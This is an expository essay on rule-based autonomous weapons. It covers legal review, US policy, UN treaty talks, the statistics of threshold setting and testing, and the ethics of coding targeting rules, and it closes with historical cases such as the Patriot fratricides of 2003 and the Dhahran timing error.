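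Lawyers reviewing a rifle can concentrate on the injuries it causes, because a soldier will decide whom to shoot. With a weapon that selects its own targets, part of that decision is in the software, so reviewers need to know whether the weapon, used as its makers intend, can be aimed at military objectives and kept away from civilians. Written rules help because a reviewer can read the conditions and ask what else would meet them. Horowitz notes that an autonomous weapon would fail the American review if nobody could use it in compliance with humanitarian law.

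Suppose that, after the review, programmers lower the imaginary gun's minimum target speed from 250 to 150 metres per second so that it can engage slower missiles. Many airliners fly at speeds within the new range while climbing or descending. The lawyers approved a gun with a different threshold, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the modified one. Article 36 doesn't specifically mention software, but the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes need a new legal opinion, as a new speed threshold probably does and a repaired display does not.

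Doctrine settings complicate the review because a crew may change them several times a day. Reviewers can deal with this by covering the full range of settings the software permits. If a permitted combination would be unlawful in foreseeable use, the programmers can block it or commanders can forbid it.

Learning in the field is harder to accommodate because the machine changes without anyone submitting the change for approval. A learned model that is frozen before deployment avoids this problem, since it stays as fixed as a list of written rules, but reviewers cannot read its conditions as they would read those rules and must rely more on tests. The need to review a system that will not change is therefore a strong argument against unsupervised learning in the field, but a much weaker one against learned systems in general.

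### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons with autonomous functions whether or not they use AI. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Verification and realistic testing must also show that the weapons function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If a system is later changed, testers must check that its safety features still work and test any new operating state.

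The clause on adaptive adversaries is hard for weapons with fixed rules to satisfy. Testers can try only the decoys and manoeuvres they think of, and the enemy keeps adapting after the trials end, so a weapon that fairly passed can fail a few months later against a new tactic.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points out that it does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon. Some types need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before fielding. Systems that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from both.

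Horowitz also stresses that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase its drafters left out on purpose. A commander can exercise human judgment when authorising force, or an operator when launching the weapon, without approving each shot. Yet in June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive supports Horowitz, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human action once activated. The two statements agree only if "the loop" includes the person who switched the weapon on, but the phrase then means very little, and Horowitz would rather drop it.

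The directive may since have changed. The White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department issued the update. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned in a letter whether 90 days left enough time for analysis, and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents.

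*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved provisions in June that emphasise human judgment and responsibility but also urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS, the bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

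Military practice doesn't always match written policy. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, so the finding is only indirect evidence of how well the department follows the directive.

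### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wanted to ban those that target people and those that are unpredictable, meaning that their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use. It also proposed requiring human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

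The Red Cross test is about whether a weapon's effects are predictable, which a simple program doesn't guarantee. A commander who sends a Harpy over a town without knowing where the radars are can predict which signals will attract it, but not what will be next to the radar it hits. CAPTOR does much better on this test in its deep-water minefields. The same preprogrammed weapon can therefore pass in one place and fail in another.

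The Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General jointly urged states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states by the midpoint of the members' review conference in November 2026. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Early on 21 November, the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".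 Whether that instrument will be binding remains open. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, calls the result non-committal, and the wording supports that description because it creates no new limit on any weapon. Existing duties such as Article 36 review continue.

Part of the disagreement is about how closely a person must supervise a machine. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Horowitz explains that the US government opposes the phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons have.

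### Pressures to keep changing the rules

Fixed rules suit places where designers can list most of what the machine will encounter. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz says that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how an autonomous weapon could work well. He considers a ground combat tank one of the hardest cases because its targets and circumstances vary so much. Few kinds of object fly low and fast toward a warship, but a truck parked outside a house may be delivering ammunition or bread, and a rule based on its size and speed would treat both cases the same way.

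Enemies also change their methods. Wiener doubted that anyone could program a learning machine from experience of real push-button war, partly because the techniques would have changed by the time enough experience had accumulated. People who write rules by hand face the same problem because they also work from past engagements. Wiener also recalled that Napoleon benefited in Italy from knowing how rigid the Austrian commander Wurmser was. An opponent who has watched a preprogrammed weapon often enough may learn its patterns and gain a similar advantage without the weapon detecting it.

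The rules can be updated, but that takes work. The invented entry for a radar-seeking munition accepted signals between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz. An enemy crew could retune its radar to 2.8 gigahertz, perhaps in an afternoon, and it would no longer match the entry. Extending the entry down to 2.7 gigahertz would cover the radar again, but also a band that many airport radars use. Programmers would then need to add a condition that distinguishes the two, testers would have to try it against both kinds of signal, and lawyers may have to review again what the weapon can attack. Keeping such entries in a separate data file shortens the job because the code doesn't have to change, but somebody still has to find out what the enemy changed and decide what belongs in the file.

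## How designers anticipate what the robot will meet

Different people usually write a munition's code and fill in its file of radar signals. Engineers write the rules during development, often years before anyone uses the weapon. They decide, for example, that the program will compare each incoming pulse with stored frequencies. Intelligence staff supply the frequencies and revise them as new recordings come in. Commanders choose the search area, the time limit and any doctrine settings last, sometimes only minutes before a mission. Each group lacks knowledge that another has. Engineers have to write the tracking code without knowing which strait a ship will patrol in eight years, and the ship's captain cannot rewrite it once the strait is known.

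### Threat libraries

A weapon such as the Harpy checks the signals it receives against a threat library, a stored list of known radars. To add a radar to the library, a force first has to record its pulses. Aircraft, ships and satellites pick up the pulses, and analysts measure them to work out which kind of radar sent them and which missile battery or ship carries it. The library entry has to allow a range around each measurement, because a radar's pulses are never exactly the same and the weapon's receiver adds error.

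A library can hold only the radar signals that somebody has recorded or guessed, so armed forces keep some radar settings unused in peacetime to prevent others from collecting them before a war. Even an accurate entry may not identify which side a radar belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both went to war with Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a munition could not distinguish their batteries by radar type alone. The commander has to account for this when choosing where the munition searches.

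The Phalanx avoids much of this work because it identifies threats by how they move. It needs no separate entry for each type of missile, and it can recognize a new type as a threat as soon as that missile enters service.

### From expected situations to a rule

Suppose engineers are designing a gun to protect a naval harbour from remote-controlled boats carrying explosives. They first list what is likely to cross the harbour's outer line, including attackers, ferries, fishing boats, patrol craft and the occasional jet ski. They choose high speed, a heading toward the piers and the lack of an identifying radio signal as proxies for the intention to ram a ship. Then they set a threshold for each proxy that needs one, such as 25 knots for speed.

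The list will have gaps, so the program also needs a default. The engineers might have the gun hold fire and alert the operator. This protects a seaplane that nobody thought of, but it lets through a new kind of attack, such as a boat that drifts in on the tide. The default also applies only when no other rule does. If a rescue launch with a dead radio races toward the piers carrying an injured sailor, it meets every condition for an attack boat, so the program treats it as one and never reaches the default.

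A checklist can remind designers of known risks missing from their first list. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) has 565 questions about the risks of handing decisions to military machines, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of such weapons and sorted into 13 categories. Engineers can rewrite the questions as requirements for the system, and commanders can go through the same questions before a mission. The checklist is less help with risks that nobody had written about by 2021.

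### Missed threats and wrong engagements

No speed threshold separates attackers from other boats perfectly, because some attackers are slow and some fishermen are in a hurry. Suppose the engineers test four thresholds on 1,000 simulated attacks and 10,000 recorded tracks of other boats, with these invented results:

| Minimum speed | Attack boats missed, of 1,000 | Other boats wrongly targeted, of 10,000 |
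|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 5 | 2,000 |
| 20 knots | 20 | 500 |
| 25 knots | 60 | 90 |
| 30 knots | 200 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 25 knots spares 410 innocent boats and lets 40 more attackers through. Raising it again to 30 knots spares only 70 more innocent boats and lets another 140 attackers through.

Adding conditions to a rule involves the same trade-off. Each one screens out some innocent boats, but it also gives an attacker another chance to avoid being identified. If a rule has five conditions and 95% of attackers meet each one, independently of the others, only about 77% will meet all five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

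The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a boat is an attacker, *M* the harm from letting an attacker through and *W* the harm from shooting at an innocent boat. Holding fire has an expected harm of *pM*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*. Firing does less expected harm only when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If shooting at an innocent boat is four times as bad as missing an attacker, the gun should fire only when *p*, the probability that the boat is an attacker, is above 0.8. The figure of four is a moral judgement that no engineering test can supply. A team makes such a judgement, perhaps without noticing, whenever it chooses a threshold.

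The value of *p* depends on the traffic as well as the rule. With the threshold at 25 knots, the gun catches 94% of attackers and wrongly targets 0.9% of other boats. On an ordinary weekend there might be 1,000 other boats for every attacker, so the gun would target about nine innocent boats per attacker, and *p* would be below 0.1. If the harbourmaster closes the harbour and only five stray boats cross the line for every attacker, *p* rises to about 0.95. Closing the harbour protects boaters far better than any threshold in the table and requires no change to the code.

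### How much testing can cover

Engineers can test the harbour rule against many more situations in a simulator than with real boats, but the number of possible situations still grows faster than they can test. Suppose they describe each situation by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark, whether the boat's radio works and whether anyone is aboard. These features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one combination per second, a simulator would finish in 12 days, but a team running ten live trials a day would need 287 years. With thirty features, even the simulator would need 34 years.

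Testers therefore choose their cases, concentrating on values just below and above each threshold, such as 24.9 and 25.1 knots, where a small coding mistake changes the result. They can also select cases so that every pair of features appears in all four possible combinations. For twenty yes-or-no features, this takes only eight tests. These tests will catch a fault that two features cause together, but they may miss one that occurs only when three features combine.

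More tests of the code also cannot show whether a rule ignores a feature that matters. If the harbour rule uses only five of the twenty features, the program has just 32 cases, and engineers can test all of them in an afternoon. Each case covers 32,768 of the full combinations. If the gun is meant to fire in only one case, the tests may confirm that it fires there and nowhere else. But whether it should fire in all 32,768 situations within that case depends on the fifteen features the rule ignores, which may include whether people are aboard.

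### What a clean test record proves

If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, too many to run live with any weapon that fires expensive missiles.

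The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running a deterministic program 3,000 times from the same state with the same inputs amounts to one trial. If engineers write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times with slightly different radar noise, the 3,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, for which the upper bound is nearly 1 in 10.

The trials must also be representative, with each situation turning up about as often as it will in use. An enemy who changes tactics breaks this assumption. Suppose the harbour gun misses half of the attackers that come in behind a ferry, and only 1 in 5,000 trials includes such an approach. If the gun has no other weakness, its failure rate in the trials is 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 trials have about a 74% chance of showing no failure at all. An enemy who discovers the weakness will send every boat in behind a ferry,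 and half of them will get through. The bound no longer applies, because it was correct only for the mixture of approaches in the trials.

Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses, and fixing each one improves the gun. But this doesn't restore the statistical bound, because the team isn't sampling at random. Stumborg and colleagues treat a mission's length and geographical extent as a separate category of risk because either can invalidate the assessments that planners made beforehand.

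### Arkin's ethical governor

Concepts in the laws of war, such as "civilian" and "excessive", are harder to turn into conditions than the boats and speeds in the harbour rule. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

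The governor does not look for targets. Another part of the program proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can act. It first turns sensor readings and map data into statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". It then compares them with written constraints, which, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains, typically specify what must not happen. In outline:

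```
IF   any prohibition applies            -> hold fire
IF   no order calls for an attack       -> hold fire
FIND the weapon and release point that
     should do the least collateral damage
IF   that damage is still too high      -> hold fire
OTHERWISE                               -> permit the attack
```

Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in the program permanently, and changing one requires special "two-key" permission. Prohibitions from the rules of engagement can change with each mission. The robot holds fire by default, so even when no prohibition protects a target, it attacks only if an order calls for it.

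Arkin's group tried a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the permitted attack zone, but the governor blocked the strike because a constraint protected cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The program found a point from which to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

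The taxi scenario depends on a judgement of proportionality. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the prototype, people rated a target's military importance from 1 to 5, and a table of hypothetical values set how much collateral damage each rating could justify. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportional. The prototype is consistent with that conclusion, since it only estimated the damage and compared it with a limit that people had already set.

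*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the more basic objection that something has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply. In wars where fighters wear no uniforms, even people find it extremely hard to tell them from civilians. In the simulation, the drone already had a confident identification of the soldiers and the convoy. Arkin's group acknowledged assuming that sensors would eventually provide such identifications, so the tests show that the constraints can work once the classification is right, but not how often it would be right in a war.

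In notes for the radio programme The World, written shortly before his 2009 book on the subject, Arkin said he meant such robots for specialised tasks alongside soldiers, in all-out wars and away from large numbers of civilians. He expected forces to use the results only in "the so-called war after next". One of his examples, clearing buildings, fits these limits badly, because civilians shelter in buildings.

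His main argument was that soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear or anger, so a robot would only have to obey the law more often than they do. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, accepts that this would be a good moral reason to build one, but thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, points out that a computer command specifies one condition and one act, so anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. A rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless cases without specifying any of them. The laws of war lie somewhere in between. A soldier who breaks them usually understands what they required, and Schieman regards that understanding as an achievement that machines generally have not matched.

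### Surrender and its proxies

Surrender is an example of a legal concept turned into a set of conditions. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that the law protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, or who has "clearly expressed an intention to surrender". Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is not such a person. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, a line in Arkin's algorithm reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and requests that friendly forces take a prisoner. This line only works if another part of the program can recognise surrender.

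A programmer might try:

```
IF   both hands are above the head
AND  no weapon is within 2 m
AND  the person has stood still for 3 s
THEN treat the person as surrendering
```

A soldier with a broken arm fails the first condition, one who drops a rifle at his feet fails the second, and one who walks slowly toward the robot with his hands up fails the third. Loosening the conditions would protect all three, but it would also help an attacker get close by pretending to surrender. Programmers have to plan for this even though pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime.

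Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that this problem has no complete solution. He holds that moral properties such as innocence cannot be reduced to physical ones, so programmers can at best make a machine comply with non-moral proxies for moral requirements. His example is a rule to shoot only at bipeds that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other bipeds. The program detects a wavelength and a shape but does not assess whether killing the person would be wrong. Miller also thinks there is probably no robust correlation between moral properties and physical proxies, and says that nobody has found one despite strenuous efforts.

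Miller is clearly right that light blue cloth is not what makes someone a lawful target, but it is less clear that a proxy must therefore be unreliable. Whether a coin is genuine depends on who minted it, which no measurement of the metal can settle. Yet vending machines test coins by properties such as size and weight and are seldom wrong. This works because mints make coins alike and forging small change hardly pays. Neither condition holds for surrender, since people give up in many different ways and a convincing fake could save an attacker's life. Miller's pessimism is therefore reasonable for surrender on a battlefield, but more because of these facts than because moral properties are irreducible.

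*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics' objection that autonomous weapons miss subtle cues of surrender or injury, but defends modern systems as a step toward less brutal warfare. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) suggests that the importance of the problem depends on how long a weapon operates. If it hits its target soon after launch, people have little chance to surrender, and using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender need not be unethical; an artillery shell cannot recognise it either. A robot that patrols for days gives people many chances to surrender, and Sparrow expects such weapons to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

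### Can moral judgement be written as rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more generally in 2015 that an autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify that judgement as an exhaustive list of principles. They held that this is impossible, so the weapon cannot exercise moral judgement. John Danaher sets out their argument in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015).

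The second premise has a long history. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle and thoughtful the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement works by general principles at all. Miller's comparison with chess also supports the premise. Chess has a fixed board and precise rules, but nobody can define "military necessity" exactly, and people keep reinterpreting it as war changes.

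Danaher doubts that either premise is certain enough to support a claim about every possible machine. The first, for example, leaves out programs that derive their own principles from sample cases. That objection does not apply to a robot with hand-written rules, the kind of machine the argument fits best.

Another objection is that even if the argument is right, it may not matter much. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to tell the people in the line of fire that they should prefer the soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede some of this. They reply that just war theory also requires combatants to act for the right reasons, which the machine cannot do, but they accept that better results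 could outweigh this strong consideration.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states should deploy autonomous weapons that match the average performance of human-operated systems, such as drones, in obeying the laws of war, including those on surrender and proportionality. To apply this standard, testers would need trials that resemble the coming war and agreement on whether the conduct in each trial was lawful.

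The strongest reply for preprogrammed weapons is that a narrow task in a narrow setting may not need moral judgement from the machine. A gun that fires only at missiles over open sea does not have to decide whether anyone is surrendering. People have already judged that destroying incoming missiles there is justified, so the rule only has to pick out missiles. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that existing systems of this kind have fixed and fairly simple targets, such as munitions in the sky, so operators can more easily understand what might trigger them. The operators are also nearby, so they can see when circumstances change and switch the system off. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had more advanced machines than the Phalanx in mind, though they thought their arguments would apply to many simpler weapons too.

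The reply works only as long as the setting stays narrow. A default of holding fire doesn't eliminate McDowell's exceptional cases, such as the rescue launch in the harbour, which met the conditions for firing. A written rule is safe without moral judgement when almost everything that meets its firing conditions is a lawful target. Miller's examples of settings that reduce the risk include trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago, though the risk rises again if families start to return.

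### Orders as deterministic clauses

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the parts of a military order that people can write as code from the parts they cannot. Planners pair paragraphs of an ordinary order with deterministic rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires. An officer approves the resulting mission plan, and an onboard device then checks each manoeuvre against the rules before the machine carries it out.

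One example is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose its radio link. Before launch, the control system loads four clauses onto a chip in the drone that govern what it does while out of contact. The drone's authority to fly the mission ends when it reaches the limits set in the plan. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of its decisions, and the control system can relay an order to stop.

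Blycha and colleagues think that thresholds, boundaries and expiry dates suit codification. Questions of context, such as whether a judgement was reasonable or whether a machine kept to the spirit of its orders, stay in ordinary language. A person, an AI model or both evaluate them, and the system can refer a doubtful act to a responsible officer. This division accommodates the case against codification well, because it does not require anyone to express "reasonable" as a number. But it is least useful where the drone most needs it, because a drone behind a mountain cannot refer anything to an officer. Its planners must either let an onboard program make the final decision or write another default.

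The proposal also covers rules of engagement, but it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. It acknowledges that a clause can omit something that turns out to matter, and that the clauses do not constrain whatever they omit. Clauses that limit the drone's area, height and flying time would not keep it out of the path of a rescue helicopter unless another clause covered other aircraft.

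## What happens when the rules meet a case nobody foresaw

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, its job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but it had no orders to defend against aircraft. Both shootdowns began when the system reported a missile that did not exist.

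### How the Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents an RAF board of inquiry's reconstruction of what happened next. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles started to track the jet.

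The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply identifying them as friendly. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria would have caught a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought, but they also match more friendly aircraft.

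A coded reply from the Tornado's transponder would still have prevented the mistake. The battery's equipment for sending the encrypted query was working. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, and the navigator checked its switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that coalition aircraft also used, although a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

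The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They queried the track, got no answer and launched. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. A separate American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

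The crew had about a minute, according to the RAF board, which had the jet's data recorder and the witness statements. ARI, an American advocacy group, puts it at less than ten seconds in a 2026 policy paper, but the board's figure is more credible. A minute was long enough to hesitate, and the board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The crew also had a poor view of the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

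The board listed eight contributory factors, several of them outside the battery. For example, the planners who wrote the route back to Ali Al Salem had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. The computer had correctly applied its criteria to the readings it received. The fault was much like the one that put the friendly jet on the imaginary gun's engagement list: the transponder was not working, and the criteria covered more than the people who wrote them intended.

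### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt (Ding, *Machine Failing*, 2024).

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before each launch. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the change in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but crews put the launchers on standby so that no missile could launch.

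On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The officer directing the batteries from battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become available fired. As the interceptor neared its predicted target, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

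US Central Command's public summary gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two versions roughly agree about the track, because a false track that arises from following a jet is also, loosely, a jet mistaken for a missile. They conflict on whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley's version has the advantage of explaining how the mistake happened, which the summary did not.

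The summary also says that the operators grew more confident as the reports from the two batteries agreed. This agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the reports were not independent. Two radars that run the same software and interfere with each other can easily make the same mistake.

### Warnings before the war and changes after it

People had foreseen both kinds of mistake. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that operational tests had shown a Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to the crews' training. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. He recalls that an Army investigator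 later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley traces part of the problem to the origin of the rules. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a commander would accept a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where rules that suited Safeguard became dangerous.

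Even rare errors were likely to matter in Iraq because Patriot batteries encountered so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas defended by Patriots. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million chances and the system went wrong once in a million, we would expect two serious mistakes. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft, despite the system's excellent record against missiles.

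After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific permission, and Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get it. The Patriots did not fire again in the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

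Other changes were aimed at the causes. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, along with new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Army added oversight to the Patriot's firing sequence and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley says the Army barely lengthened training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

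### Phalanx guns and friendly targets

In the Tornado case, a rule worked exactly as written and still selected the wrong object. This happened twice more in the 1990s with the Phalanx gun, whose rules depend on movement and do not check for a friendly reply.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri. Her crew launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that draw missiles away by returning a strong radar echo. A nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx gun set to acquire targets automatically, and the gun fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one. The accident resulted from the combination of the Missouri's chaff and the Jarrett's automatic gun mode, each of which was suited to a missile attack.

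In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for it, but the gun locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer on the destroyer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the area the gun could engage. The officer made the decisive mistake, but the gun fired on the aircraft because it satisfied the gun's rules, which had no way to identify it as friendly.

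### Broken parts and faulty code

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun meant to fire at practice targets killed nine soldiers during a South African exercise. Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, describes an automated gun that "went haywire" and sprayed 35-millimetre shells at troops nearby, and treats the case as a warning about autonomous robots. The cause is disputed. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, but the South African military later blamed a mechanical failure. If a part broke, no rule selected the soldiers as a target, and better-written tactics would not have saved them. The accident is therefore poor evidence about preprogrammed decisions, although it shows why a gun needs physical limits on where it can point.

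A Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War is a much clearer example of a software fault. An Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery meant to intercept such missiles failed to engage this one because of a timing error in its code.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth. Binary notation cannot express one tenth exactly in a limited number of digits, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the count had reached 3.6 million, and the error was

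3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 1,700 metres per second covers about 580 metres in that time, so the tracking program searched for it in the wrong place. The same battery could have tracked the same missile shortly after a restart, because restarting resets the clock's count, which is part of the program's state.

Ding emphasises that technical specialists already knew about the programmers' small arithmetic error and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it, and that wrong assumption made the error deadly.

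### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire, though people often cite the case as a failure of the ship's automated system, Aegis. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

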